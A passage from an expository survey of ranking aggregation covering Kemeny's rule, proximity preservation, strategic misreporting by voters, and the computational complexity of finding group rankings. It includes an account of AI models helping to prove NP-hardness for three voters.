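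They used this distance to map a large part of Preflib, a public library of preference data, with profiles of 3 to about 2,600 options and 4 to about 64,000 voters. None came close to an even split between opposite rankings. The closest included some film rankings with three or four options and some elections for president of the American Psychological Association, where academics and clinicians were in tension. The small number of options may partly explain this, since the polarization index tends to be higher for short lists. Preflib also contains figure skating results and Formula 1 seasons, so the map is not good evidence of how common polarized electorates are.

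### Groups that rank known facts

When the options have a correct order, it is possible to check whether a group ranking is closer to it than the members' own rankings are. Steyvers, Lee and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, gave 78 students 17 tasks, each with ten items to put in order. The tasks included ordering US presidents by date and cities by population, and the students worked independently. The average swap distances from the correct order, out of a maximum of 45, were:

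| Ranking | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Random guess (expected) | 22.5 |
| Average student | 13.3 |
| Most common ranking | 9.67 |
| Best student across all tasks | 7.8 |
| Borda order | 7.47 |
| Each of two statistical models | 7.29 |

The Borda order was closer to the truth than the best student's rankings, but only by a third of a swap, and some students beat the group on individual tasks. Identifying the best student also required knowing the answers. The most common ranking was less reliable because students rarely agreed on all ten places. In eight tasks, no two students gave the same ranking.

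The spread of the students' rankings helped explain some of the group's errors. For the Ten Commandments, many students were about 22 swaps from the group's answer, the distance expected from guessing. A version of Mallows's model that allows for guessers came within 7 swaps of the correct order, while the Borda order, which gave everyone equal weight, was 12 away.

Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, analysed 23 data sets, including those 17 tasks and several predictions of sports results. The group rankings were typically closer to the truth than 80 or 90 per cent of the participants' rankings. Their model also estimated each person's expertise without using the correct answers, by giving more credit to people whose rankings were close to the combined one. These estimates correlated with actual accuracy at above 0.9 in many tasks, but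 at only 0.47 when people ordered materials by hardness.

Closeness to the group is a good sign of expertise when people make different mistakes, but not when most of them share a misconception. High agreement within a group therefore does not prove that its ranking is correct. The group rankings of European cities by population and of teams by Super Bowl appearances were worse than those of a sizeable minority of participants. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) studies a method for such cases, in which people also predict how others will answer. The method favours answers that are more popular than people predicted, and can recover the correct order even when the experts are in the minority.

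### Lasting change in a social order

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), in *Sustained social mobility and the Kemeny rule*, use swap distances to measure how much an event such as a revolution changes the ranking of social classes. They compare the ranking in each later period with the original one and add up the distances. In their example, aristocrats start at the top, followed by capitalists and then workers:

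| Period | Ranking | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Aristocrats, capitalists, workers | 0 |
| First | Workers, capitalists, aristocrats | 3 |
| Second | Capitalists, workers, aristocrats | 2 |
| Third | Aristocrats, workers, capitalists | 1 |

The distances from the original order add up to 6 over the three periods, compared with 9 if the complete reversal had lasted throughout. Kemeny's method minimizes the same kind of sum, with voters in place of periods and the group ranking in place of the original order.

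Bossert and colleagues derive the measure from three axioms. The first requires the total to fall when one period's ranking moves closer to the original. The second requires that if every later ranking is reversed, the old and new totals add up to the largest possible total. The third, as printed, requires any two different histories to have totals at least 1 apart. Their measure fails this axiom, because swapping the top two classes and swapping the bottom two both give a distance of 1. The proof still works if the axiom applies only to histories that differ by a single swap in one period.

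The first two axioms already refer to the swap distance, as Bossert and colleagues acknowledge, so they offer little independent reason to choose it. The second also fails when classes can tie. If capitalists and workers share second place behind the aristocrats, reversing the ranking changes only two of the three pairs.

The total does not show when the changes happened. A reversal that fades (distances of 3, 2 and 1), a change that grows (1, 2 and 3) and a partial change that stays constant (2, 2 and 2) all add up to 6. Someone who wants to know whether a change lasted should therefore look at the distance in each period as well as the total. It would also help to know how far apart the classes were, since two classes of nearly equal standing can change places without much changing in the society.

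## How far a group ranking moves when a voter changes

If one member of a hiring committee swaps two neighbouring applicants in their ranking, it seems reasonable to expect the committee's ranking to change little, if at all. Distances make this expectation precise by measuring the change in both the votes and the result. In 1987 Nick Baigent proved that one natural version of it conflicts with two modest requirements.

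### Baigent's theorem

The modest requirements are anonymity and respect for unanimity. Anonymity means the group ranking stays the same if voters exchange ballots. Respect for unanimity means that if all voters submit the same ranking, the group adopts it.

Baigent's third condition, proximity preservation, compares changing a profile P to Q with changing it to R. Let D(P, Q), the distance between P and Q, be the sum of the distances between each voter's rankings in the two profiles. If D(P, Q) is smaller than D(P, R), the group ranking for Q must be at least as close to the group ranking for P as the group ranking for R is. No rule meets all three conditions, whatever the metric for individual rankings.

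Two voters are enough to see why:

| Profile | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| P | ABC | ACB |
| Q | ABC | ABC |
| R | ACB | ABC |

R is P with the ballots exchanged, so by anonymity the two have the same group ranking. Q is only one swap from P, while R is two, so proximity preservation requires Q to have the same group ranking as P too. The same argument applies to the profile in which both voters submit ACB. The two unanimous profiles must therefore have the same group ranking, but respect for unanimity requires ABC for one and ACB for the other.

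With more voters, they can change from ABC to ACB one at a time. While they are divided, the next voter's change takes one swap. Exchanging the ballots of two voters who disagree takes two swaps and cannot affect the result. The group ranking therefore never changes as the voters move from unanimous ABC to unanimous ACB.

Eckert and Lane (2002), in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*, use this argument to prove a stronger result: an anonymous rule that preserves proximity must return the same ranking for every profile. Their proof only requires that a profile counts as further away when at least one voter's ranking moves further and nobody's moves less. They therefore do not need to add up the voters' distances, which would assume that one voter's swap is comparable with another's.

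Some ways of comparing profiles fail even that test. If the distance between two profiles is the largest change in any single voter's ranking, Q and R are both one swap from P, and the proof no longer works. With only two options, any two different profiles are equally far apart under this distance, so any rule preserves proximity, including majority voting.

### Is proximity preservation reasonable?

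Baigent's condition says that small changes in the votes should not have larger effects than big ones. Huang (2004), in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, points out that it also rules out big changes having smaller effects than small ones, which is much harder to defend. Suppose two of five voters prefer A to B and three prefer B to A. If one B supporter switches, A wins. If both A supporters switch instead, B still wins. The bigger change has the smaller effect, so majority voting violates the condition.

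Huang also shows that anonymity is not the source of the trouble. With three or more voters, no rule preserves proximity if every ranking is the result of some unanimous profile. This excludes even a dictatorship, since one swap by the dictator changes the result and any number of swaps by everybody else does not. (Huang's proof also closes a gap in Baigent's, which has a problem when the number of voters is odd.)

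Another objection is that the distance between profiles depends on who submitted each ranking. P and R contain the same two rankings, so an anonymous rule gives the same result for both, yet they are two swaps apart. Eckert (2004), in *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework*, reformulates the condition in the spirit of anonymity, but finds that it still conflicts with a very weak requirement about compensating for pivotal changes.

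Huang proposes a weaker condition that compares the profiles voter by voter. The group ranking for Q has to be at least as close to P's only if every voter's ranking moves less in Q than in R. Huang calls this clearly rational, but Kemeny's rule violates it:

| | Original | Smaller changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | ABC | BAC | BCA |
| Voters 2 and 3 | ABC | ABC | ACB |
| Voters 4 and 5 | BAC | BAC | ABC |
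| Kemeny ranking | ABC | BAC | ABC |

Every voter moves further in the last column, but their changes offset one another and the group ranking stays the same. None of the three profiles contains a majority cycle, so every rule that follows majorities when there is no cycle gives these results. A group seems to have little reason to object to them.

*The proximity condition* examines the requirement that when a profile moves closer to one person's view, the group's result should not move further from that view. Only dictatorships satisfy both this requirement and a version of the Pareto criterion, which makes the group respect preferences that everyone shares.

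### How a Kemeny ranking can jump

The conflict with proximity preservation does not show how large a jump can be. Kemeny's rule can make large ones, as ten voters and four options illustrate:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | ADBC |
| 3 | BCAD |
| 3 | CADB |
| 1 | ABCD |

ABCD and CADB tie for the smallest total swap distance, at 21, and no other ranking has a total below 23. If the last voter swaps B and C, the total for ABCD rises to 22 and the total for CADB falls to 20, so CADB wins. If one of the first three voters swaps D and B instead, the totals change the other way and ABCD wins. One swap by one voter therefore decides between two rankings that are three swaps apart and put every option in a different place.

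The transition is not gradual because the majorities form two cycles that share the majority for B over C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A; B also beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The group can break both cycles by overruling the 7 to 3 majority for B over C, or by overruling the 6 to 4 majorities for C over A and for D over B. Both options produce the same total disagreement with voters' pairwise preferences, but a mixture of the two produces more.

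*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* constructs a profile with exactly two Kemeny rankings for any number of options m ≥ 4. The two rankings are m(m−1)/2 − m + 1 swaps apart, so with ten options they disagree on 36 of the 45 pairs. For five or more options, this is the largest possible distance between two Kemeny rankings when no others tie with them.

The paper also identifies which pairs of rankings can tie in this way. Two disagreements between a pair of rankings are linked if they share an option and the rankings agree about the other two options. Two rankings can be the only Kemeny rankings of some profile if and only if these links connect all their disagreements. For example, ABCD and CADB disagree about A and C, B and C, and B and D. The first two disagreements are linked because both rankings put A above B, and the last two because both put C above D. Exact opposites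 have no links, so they can never be the only two Kemeny rankings.

Borda's method limits such jumps on long lists. When a voter swaps two neighbouring options, only those options' scores change, by one point each, so only pairs that include at least one of them can change order. With ten options, that is at most 17 pairs.

Even when the Kemeny ranking jumps, the quality of the old ranking barely changes. One swap by one voter changes any ranking's total by at most 1, so the old ranking's total is at most 2 higher than the new one's. A committee worried about jumps could publish all the rankings whose totals are within a few swaps of the smallest. In the example, C appears in every place from first to last among the rankings with totals of up to 23.

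### Gaining by misreporting

A voter who can change the group ranking a lot may have a reason to submit a false ranking. Whether the voter gains depends on which group rankings they prefer. The usual assumption is that they prefer rankings closer to their own. A voter whose true ranking is ABC then likes ABC best, BAC and ACB equally well, BCA and CAB less, and CBA least. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can bring the result closer to their true ranking by submitting a different one.

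Suppose two more voters, with the opposite rankings DBCA and ACBD, join the ten in the last example. They add 6 to every total, so ABCD and CADB still tie. If the group settles ties alphabetically, the result is ABCD, which agrees with the DBCA voter only in putting B above C. If this voter reverses B and C and reports DCBA, the result becomes CADB, which agrees with the voter's true ranking on two pairs, C above A and D above B.

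With more options, the same trick is worth much more. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* measures the gain by dividing the number of pairs on which the result agrees with the voter after misreporting by the number before. The worst cases, for four or more options, are:

| Rule | Largest ratio | With ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | from m(m−1)/2 − m to m(m−1)/2 | 35 to 45 |
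| Squared Kemeny | m(m−1)/2 | 45 |
| Borda, plurality | no limit | no limit |
| Minimal Compromise | m − 2 | 8 |

Under the squared Kemeny rule, a voter who agrees with the result on a single pair can sometimes turn it into exactly their own ranking. A relative gain with no limit may be less serious than it sounds, because if a voter initially agrees with the result on no pairs, dividing by zero makes any gain infinite. The gain is at most m − 2 pairs under plurality, but can be about m²/4 under Borda's method. Under Kemeny's rule and the squared rule, a voter whose ranking is the exact reverse of the result cannot change it.

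The Minimal Compromise rule orders options by the worst place that any voter gives them. Its ratio is the lowest possible among rules that score each option by how often it appears in each place and never contradict a unanimous preference. But any voter can send an option to the bottom group by ranking it last. In a large electorate, every option is likely to get at least one last place, so the result may depend entirely on the tie-breaking method.

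These are worst cases, and to exploit one a voter has to know the others' rankings well enough to recognize a near tie, which takes effort. Small committees with long lists can also choose a rule that leaves less to gain from misreporting. When n voters rank m alternatives, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule guarantees that each voter agrees with the group ranking on at least m(m−1)/(2n) pairs, rounded down. Three people ranking ten applicants would each agree with the result on at least 15 of the 45 pairs, so misreporting could at most triple a member's agreement.

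### The impossibility theorems

Walter Bossert and Ton Storcken first studied misreporting with these distance-based preferences, in *Strategy-proofness of social welfare functions* (1992). They proved that, with at least four options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule can both produce every possible ranking and satisfy a technical independence condition. Athanasoglou (2016) points out that their version of strategyproofness requires that no group of voters can gain by misreporting together, which is much stronger than protection against one dishonest voter.

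The 2026 theorem needs only protection against single voters. It says that no anonymous rule is strategyproof and puts X above Y whenever all the voters do, if there are

- five or more options and an even number of voters, or
- four options and a number of voters divisible by four.

The proof starts from two cases, one with five options and two voters, the other with four options and four voters. For the first case, a computer program wrote the conditions as a logical formula with 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses, and another program showed that the formula cannot be satisfied. A proof checker confirmed the whole theorem.

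Two arguments extend the result to longer lists and larger groups. If a suitable rule existed for more options, one could apply it to a shorter list by adding the extra options to the bottom of everyone's ranking, in the same order. Unanimity would keep them at the bottom of the group ranking, and deleting them would give a suitable rule for the shorter list. If a suitable rule existed for a multiple of the number of voters, one could apply it to the smaller group by replacing each voter with several copies. When the copies misreport one after another, no step brings the group ranking closer to their true ranking, so the original voter cannot gain by misreporting either.

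The restriction to even numbers of voters cannot be dropped, because suitable rules exist for four options with three or five voters. With five or more options and an odd number of voters, no suitable rule exists if the group must also follow any preference that all but one voter share.

A related theorem shows that, with four options and three or more voters, no rule is strategyproof if it follows the majorities whenever they form a ranking. Kemeny's rule follows them in this way, so it is not strategyproof in this case, although it is for up to three options with suitable tie-breaking.

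Each remaining way to get a strategyproof rule has a drawback. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, drop anonymity and find strategyproof rules that give one person outsize influence, which committees of the others limit. Picking a voter at random and adopting that person's ranking is anonymous and strategyproof, but it leaves the result to chance. Storcken, in *Strategy-proof preference rules*, shows that voting separately on each pair is strategyproof if preferences do not have to be transitive, though the group may then get a cycle instead of a ranking.

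Bossert and Sprumont (2014) weaken strategyproofness to require only that misreporting never produces a ranking between the honest result and the voter's own. Kemeny's rule always meets this condition. In the twelve-voter example, CADB is not between the honest result ABCD and the voter's ranking DBCA, because both rank B above C and CADB ranks C above B. CADB agrees with the voter on two pairs that ABCD did not, but disagrees on one that ABCD had right, so calling the change a gain depends on counting all pairs equally.

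The danger is also smaller when all the possible rankings lie on one shortest route between two opposites, as they might if voters differ only on a left–right scale. With an odd number of voters, Kemeny's rule then picks the median position. A voter can move the median only by reporting a position on the other side of it, which moves it further from the voter's true position. The squared rule picks the average, which voters can pull towards themselves by exaggerating. In the earlier example with voters at 0, 2, 4 and 10 swaps from ABCDE, the average is 4. If the 30 per cent at position 2 all reported position 0, the average would fall to 3.4, and the result would move one swap closer to their true position.

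### Do voters prefer the nearer ranking?

A voter who cares only about first place may not prefer the group ranking closest to their own. If that voter's ranking is ABCD, then BACD is one adjacent swap away and ADCB is three, but only ADCB puts A first. Such a voter can have a reason to misreport even when doing so brings the result no closer to their true ranking. Suppose two voters submit ABC, two submit CAB and one submits BCA. ABC and CAB tie under Kemeny's rule, and alphabetical tie-breaking selects ABC. If the BCA voter reports CBA instead, the result becomes CAB. Both results are two swaps from BCA, but the second puts C first instead of A, the voter's last choice.

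Athanasoglou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when a department does not know which applicants will accept an offer. A professor who ranks three applicants ABC should be indifferent between BAC and ACB by swap distance, because both are one swap away. But ACB matches the professor's own choice from more of the possible sets of available applicants, as with Baldiga and Green's random menus.

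Dropping the assumption does not restore strategyproofness, however. If voters care only about who comes first, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the classic result on strategic voting for a single winner, implies that no reasonable rule is strategyproof unless it relies on chance. Athanasoglou and colleagues report that if voters may have any preferences that respect betweenness, the only strategyproof rules that treat the options alike are dictatorships. It is an open question whether some weighting between "only first place matters" and "all pairs count equally" would allow an attractive strategyproof rule.

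Defenders of the assumption can also argue that a group already makes it when it minimizes total swap distance to satisfy its members. Such a group treats a ranking as better for a member the closer it is to that member's own, so it is fair to judge misreporting by the same measure. This argument fails if the group uses Kemeny's rule to estimate a correct ranking, because honest judges want the correct ranking rather than the one closest to their own first guess.

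A committee can check the assumption by asking a member who ranks the applicants ABC whether they would rather see BAC or ACB. The assumption fits if the member has no preference, but if they clearly prefer ACB, a distance that gives more weight to the top of the ranking fits better.

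## The cost of computing distances and group rankings

A computer can quickly measure the distance between two rankings, even when they contain a million options. Finding the ranking nearest to a group's rankings takes only a moment with ten options, but can be extremely slow when the list is long.

### Measuring the distance between two rankings

The direct way to find a swap distance is to check every pair of options. That works well for five options, which form 10 pairs, but a thousand options form 499,500 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion.

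A faster method adapts merge sort, which sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the results. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, explain how to count reversed pairs during the merging. To compare DBEAC with ABCDE, the method sorts DBEAC into the order ABCDE and adds up the options that each one passes on the way:

| Step | Result | Reversed pairs |
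|---|---|---|
| Merge D with B | BD | 1 (B passes D) |
| Merge A with C | AC | 0 |
| Merge E with AC | ACE | 2 (A and C pass E) |
| Merge BD with ACE | ABCDE | 3 (A passes B and D, C passes D) |

The swap distance is therefore 6. In the last step, A goes ahead of B while D is still behind B, so the method can add 2 without comparing A with D. It makes eight comparisons instead of ten. The saving grows quickly with the length of the list. A thousand options take fewer than 9,000 comparisons, and a million take fewer than 19 million. The work grows in proportion to m log m instead of m². A special data structure reduces it slightly further, to m log m divided by log log m.

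Bansal and Fernández-Baca extend both fast methods to rankings with ties. They first count the weak disagreements in time proportional to m, with a separate count for the ties in each ranking.

To count strong disagreements, the method merges whole groups of tied options and ignores pairs that are tied in the other ranking. For the two committee members, sorting AE(BCD) into the order of ABC(DE) moves B, C and D past E, but D and E are tied in ABC(DE), so only two of these pairs count. Together, the counts are enough to calculate the Kemeny distance, the Hausdorff distance, or the distance with any other penalty p. Merging is especially fast if one ranking has few groups. For example, a ranking based on whole-number hotel ratings from 0 to 5 has at most six groups, so the time is almost proportional to the number of hotels.

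When a ballot leaves options out, we can ask how close the voter's full ranking could be to a given one. Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, show that this is also quick to compute. Their method keeps the missing options in the same order as in the given ranking and inserts them one at a time wherever they add the fewest disagreements. Suppose a voter ranks only E and A, in that order, and the given ranking is ABCDE. The completion BCDEA is at distance 4, and none is closer, because any ranking with E above A must also disagree with ABCDE about where each of B, C and D stands relative to A or E. Counting only the pair that the voter ranked would give a distance of 1.

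The footrule needs even less work, since it takes one subtraction for each option.

### Overruling the cheapest set of majorities

To find a Kemeny ranking, it helps to split the cost of each pair of options into two parts. The smaller side is the number of voters in the minority, and the margin is the majority minus the minority. The total swap distance of any group ranking is then

total = sum of the smaller sides + sum of the margins of the majorities it overrules.

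The first sum is the same for every group ranking, so only the second affects which ranking has the lowest total. In the nine-voter cycle, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2 and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the smaller sides add up to 9. ABC contradicts only the majority for C over A, whose margin is 1, so its total is 10. BCA contradicts only the majority for A over B, whose margin is 3, so its total is 12. CAB contradicts only the majority for B over C, whose margin is 5, so its total is 14.

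One can draw each majority as an arrow between two options, labelled with its margin. Finding a Kemeny ranking then means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal removes every cycle. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem.

Longer lists can contain a huge number of cycles that share arrows. Reversing one strong arrow may break several cycles that would otherwise each need their own reversal, as in the earlier ten-voter example, so a method that handles cycles one at a time can miss the best solution.

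Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy with two voters. Any pair they disagree about adds 1 to the total distance, whichever way the group ranking orders it. The total rises further only if the group ranking reverses a preference both voters share. The Kemeny rankings are therefore all the rankings that keep every shared preference, and each voter's own ranking is one of them.

### How few voters make the problem hard?

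A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Dominik Peters traces the later history in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. The minimum feedback arc set problem was already known to be NP-hard, so the proof only needed to show that voters can produce any pattern of arrows, which David McGarvey had done in 1953. To make a majority prefer A to B without affecting any other pair, he added two voters. One ranks A first, B second and then the rest in some order. The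 other ranks the rest first, in the reverse order, and then A and B. They agree that A is better than B and cancel out on every other pair.

This construction uses two voters for each arrow, or 90 for ten options. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026), three voters can produce every pattern of majorities on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. The smallest pattern that five voters cannot produce has between 13 and 22 options. A proof that the problem is hard for a few voters must therefore use hard cases built from patterns that those voters can produce.

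In 2001, Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proved that finding a group ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the voters' rankings is NP-hard even with four voters. The result extends to every larger even number of voters, because adding two voters with opposite rankings doesn't change which group ranking is best. They also asked whether the problem is NP-hard with three voters.

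The problem took longer to settle for odd numbers of voters because they can never tie on a pair, so there is an arrow between every two options. Until the mid-2000s, researchers did not know whether the feedback arc set problem was hard for such patterns. In 2019, Georg Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven voters can produce hard ones, which settled every odd number from seven up but left three and five open. In March 2026, Jain and Thakur still described the case of three rankings as a long-standing open problem.

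### The proofs for three voters

Peters proved in July 2026 that Kemeny aggregation is NP-hard for three voters. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. Adding two voters with opposite rankings extends the result to five, so the problem is now known to be hard for every fixed number of voters from three up.

Both proofs start from the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two sets so that as many links as possible join points in different sets. The proofs convert any network into three rankings whose Kemeny ranking reveals the best division, so a fast method for finding the Kemeny ranking of three voters would also solve the maximum cut problem quickly.

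Peters's basic building block has six options, which the three voters rank AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF. The voters split two to one on all 15 pairs. The majorities match the order ABCDEF except that they prefer D to A, E to B and F to C. This creates cycles, including D-A-B, E-B-C and F-C-D, which have no pair in common, so every ranking must contradict at least three majorities. Only two of the 720 orders contradict exactly three: ABCDEF and DAEBFC. Both have a total swap distance of 18 from the voters' rankings, but they differ on six pairs.

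The proof uses one such block for each point in the network. A point goes on the left side if the group ranking puts its block in the first order, and on the right if it puts the block in the second order. For each link, the proof adds two more options. One adds less to the total distance if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the other adds less if at least one end is on the right. Both reductions apply only when the link crosses between the sides, so the total distance is smallest when as many links as possible cross.

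The extra options must not disturb the blocks, so the proof replaces each of the six options in a block with a very large number of copies. A network of only ten points then produces almost 880 million options. The proof still works because the number of options grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the network. But the theorem doesn't show how hard the problem is for a list of 20 or 50 options.

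AI models found most of the proof. Peters had been asking them for some time to prove hardness for five voters, with little success. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra then found a proof after working on its own for about six hours and 45 minutes. Peters's prompt included the paper behind the seven-voter result and warned the model against trying to produce the same pattern with five voters, an approach used in earlier attempts. The proof was complicated and used a building block of 26 options.

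Peters next asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to work on the three-voter case. It made little progress but produced notes and scripts. Starting from these and the five-voter proof, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof for three voters in roughly four hours. Peters's own mathematical contribution was mainly to simplify that proof, including a change that allowed a smaller building block. Peters also used Claude models to help write a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Lean confirmed that the conversion from networks to rankings is correct.

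Related questions are hard for three voters too. Madarasi shows that finding which option comes first in a Kemeny ranking is at least as hard as finding the whole ranking. It is also hard to check whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Its total distance can be computed quickly, and finding a ranking with a smaller total would show that it is not a Kemeny ranking, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. According to Peters, the squared Kemeny rule is hard for three voters, and so is finding a ranking that minimizes the largest distance to any voter.

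### The two-thirds threshold

Finding the Kemeny ranking is easy if more than two thirds of the voters support the majority on every pair. If such majorities formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each voter's ranking could agree with at most two of these three preferences, so the three majorities' shares of the vote could add up to at most two. But three shares of more than two thirds add up to more than two, so no such cycle can exist. Longer cycles are also impossible, because when every pair has a majority, a longer cycle always implies a cycle of three. The majorities therefore form a ranking, which is the Kemeny ranking.

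Madarasi proves that this threshold is exact. The problem is NP-hard if the majorities only have to reach two thirds, as when three voters split two to one on every pair. With four voters, the problem is easy if at least three agree on every pair, but hard if some pairs may be tied.

The threshold describes the worst case. Many groups with smaller majorities have no cycles, and their Kemeny rankings are just as easy to find. A committee can check for cycles by comparing every pair of options, then looking for one that beats all the others, then one that beats all the rest, and so on. If there is such an option at every step, the resulting order is the Kemeny ranking.

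### Short lists

NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as lists get longer. When the list is short, a computer can try every order. Five options have 120 possible orders, and for each order the computer adds up the voters overruled on each of 10 pairs, which makes 1,200 additions in total. Ten options have 3,628,800 orders with 45 pairs each, or about 163 million additions, which a computer doing 100 million additions a second would finish in under two seconds.

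A method called dynamic programming needs far fewer calculations. The cost of putting an option below a set of others does not depend on the order of those others, so the method can find the best order for every set of two options, then every set of three, and so on. For each set, it tries each option in last place and adds the cost of putting it there to the smallest total for the remaining options, which it has already found.

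For the nine voters in the cycle, the best orders of two options are AB, with 3 voters overruled, CA with 4 and BC with 2. The last step compares three possibilities:

| Last option | Best order of the other two | Voters overruled on those two | Voters overruled by putting it last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BC | 2 | 6 + 4 | 12 |
| B | CA | 4 | 3 + 7 | 14 |
| C | AB | 3 | 5 + 2 | 10 |

C should come last, after A and B, which gives ABC. The advantage over trying every order is small with three options but grows quickly:

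| | 5 options | 10 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible orders | 120 | 3,628,800 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Additions when trying every order | 1,200 | 163,296,000 | about 4.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Sets of options | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Additions with dynamic programming | 160 | 23,040 | 99,614,720 |

At 100 million additions a second, ranking 20 options would take about one second with dynamic programming and about 146,000 years by trying every order. Each further option doubles the number of sets of options, so memory runs out somewhere beyond 30 options. Romano and colleagues use a similar method to find the best group ranking of a fixed number of top places, with all other options tied for last. They first rule out options that cannot be in those places, then apply the method if no more than 22 remain.

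The number of voters has little effect on computing time, because both methods use only the pairwise tally. Building the tally for 10,000 voters and ten options means recording 450,000 preferences, but the search then takes as long as it would for three voters.

Dynamic programming does not work for the squared Kemeny rule, because squaring a voter's whole distance makes the amount one pair adds to the total depend on the other pairs. With five options, trying every order is still easy, since comparing all 120 possible group rankings with all 120 possible votes takes at most 14,400 distances.

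### Exact answers for long lists

A longer list can be split if every option in one set beats every option outside it. That set then comes first in every Kemeny ranking, and the two parts can be ordered separately. If 30 options split into three sets of ten, dynamic programming compares about 15,000 choices of last option instead of 16 billion.

Other rules settle the order of individual pairs. One of the simplest in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) puts X above Y if X's margin over Y is larger than the combined margins of all the options that beat X. Suppose a ranking puts Y above X. Moving X to just above Y reduces the total by X's margin over Y. Passing the options in between can increase the total, but by no more than the combined margins of those that beat X. Since X's margin over Y is larger, the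 move always improves the ranking.

Among the nine voters, B beats C by 5, and only A beats B, by 3, so B comes above C. A beats B by 3, and only C beats A, by 1, so A comes above B. Together these give the ranking ABC without any search. On longer lists, settling some pairs limits which options can stand between others, so applying the rule again may settle more pairs. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) gives conditions that also determine when two options can or must share a place.

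For the pairs that remain, researchers often use integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no decisions. Each decision sets the order of one pair of options, and for each set of three options, two conditions rule out the two possible cycles. Ten options need 45 decisions and 240 conditions, while a hundred need 4,950 decisions and 323,400 conditions. The solver first allows fractional answers, which makes the problem much easier and gives a lower limit on the total. It then tries both orders for pairs with fractional answers and drops any branch that cannot beat the best ranking found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no better ranking exists.

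*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) reports that a commercial solver's running time quickly becomes unreasonably long and highly unstable from about 100 options. The solver is much faster when it is given the order of pairs that other rules have already settled.

Romano and colleagues save time by starting without the conditions that rule out cycles and adding only those that a trial solution breaks. On a desktop computer, they solved 3,600 simulated problems with 10 to 50 options in at most 26 seconds each. With ties allowed, a real data set with 170 options took 71 seconds and one with 351 options took 37 minutes. The time depends heavily on how much the voters disagree, so the number of options alone predicts it poorly.

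Integer programming can also find every ranking that ties for the smallest total distance. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) finds them by solving the problem repeatedly, each time adding a condition that excludes the solution just found, until the total rises.

### Approximate answers

Some quick methods have a guaranteed limit on how far their total swap distance can be above the minimum. For the footrule's median ranking, the limit is twice the minimum. Phung and Hamel list a limit of four times for Copeland's method, which ranks options by their number of pairwise wins, and five times for ordering options by the total votes against them in all pairwise contests. That order is the same as Borda's. Of these three methods, only Copeland's always puts a Condorcet winner first. (Phung and Hamel also say that finding the footrule's median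 ranking takes time proportional to m log m, but the assignment method starts from a table of m² costs and takes longer.)

An even simpler method is to adopt the ranking of the voter with the smallest total distance to the others. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two voters is at most the sum of their distances to the Kemeny ranking. Adding up these inequalities over all pairs of voters shows that the chosen ranking's total distance is less than twice the minimum. With three voters, it is at most a third above the minimum. In Peters's six-option block, each voter's own ranking has a total distance of 20, compared with the minimum of 18.

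Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, note that when every pair has a majority, a fast method can get within any chosen margin of error above zero, though such methods can become very slow as the margin shrinks. The paper also gives fast exact methods for certain patterns of majorities, in which counting separate cycles, as in Peters's block, always gives the exact amount of change needed to remove them all.

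These guarantees mean little when a group is closely divided. In Peters's block, the three voters make 45 pairwise comparisons, and any ranking overrules at least 18 of them. Reversing a ranking that overrules only 18 gives one that overrules the other 27, which is the worst possible result. Since 27 is only one and a half times 18, even this reversed ranking would meet a guarantee of twice the minimum.

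The sum of the smaller sides is often a more useful check because it gives a lower limit on the total for the particular group. If a ranking's total is 1 per cent above this sum, it is at most 1 per cent above the minimum. Romano and colleagues use a version of this limit for rankings with ties to test their method, BOLT. BOLT starts from several rankings, including the Borda order, Copeland's order and the voters' own rankings. It moves one option at a time to the position that reduces the total most, either alone or in a tie. It then keeps the order fixed and finds the best way to divide it into tied groups. It repeats these steps until the total stops falling.

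On 85 real data sets with between 100 and about 2,800 options, BOLT's median total was 0.68 per cent above the lower limit, compared with 0.96 per cent for the best published results of an earlier method. The slowest run took 142 seconds. BOLT found the best ranking for the data set with 170 options in less than a second. It also took less than a second on the data set with 351 options, but its total was 22 above the smallest.

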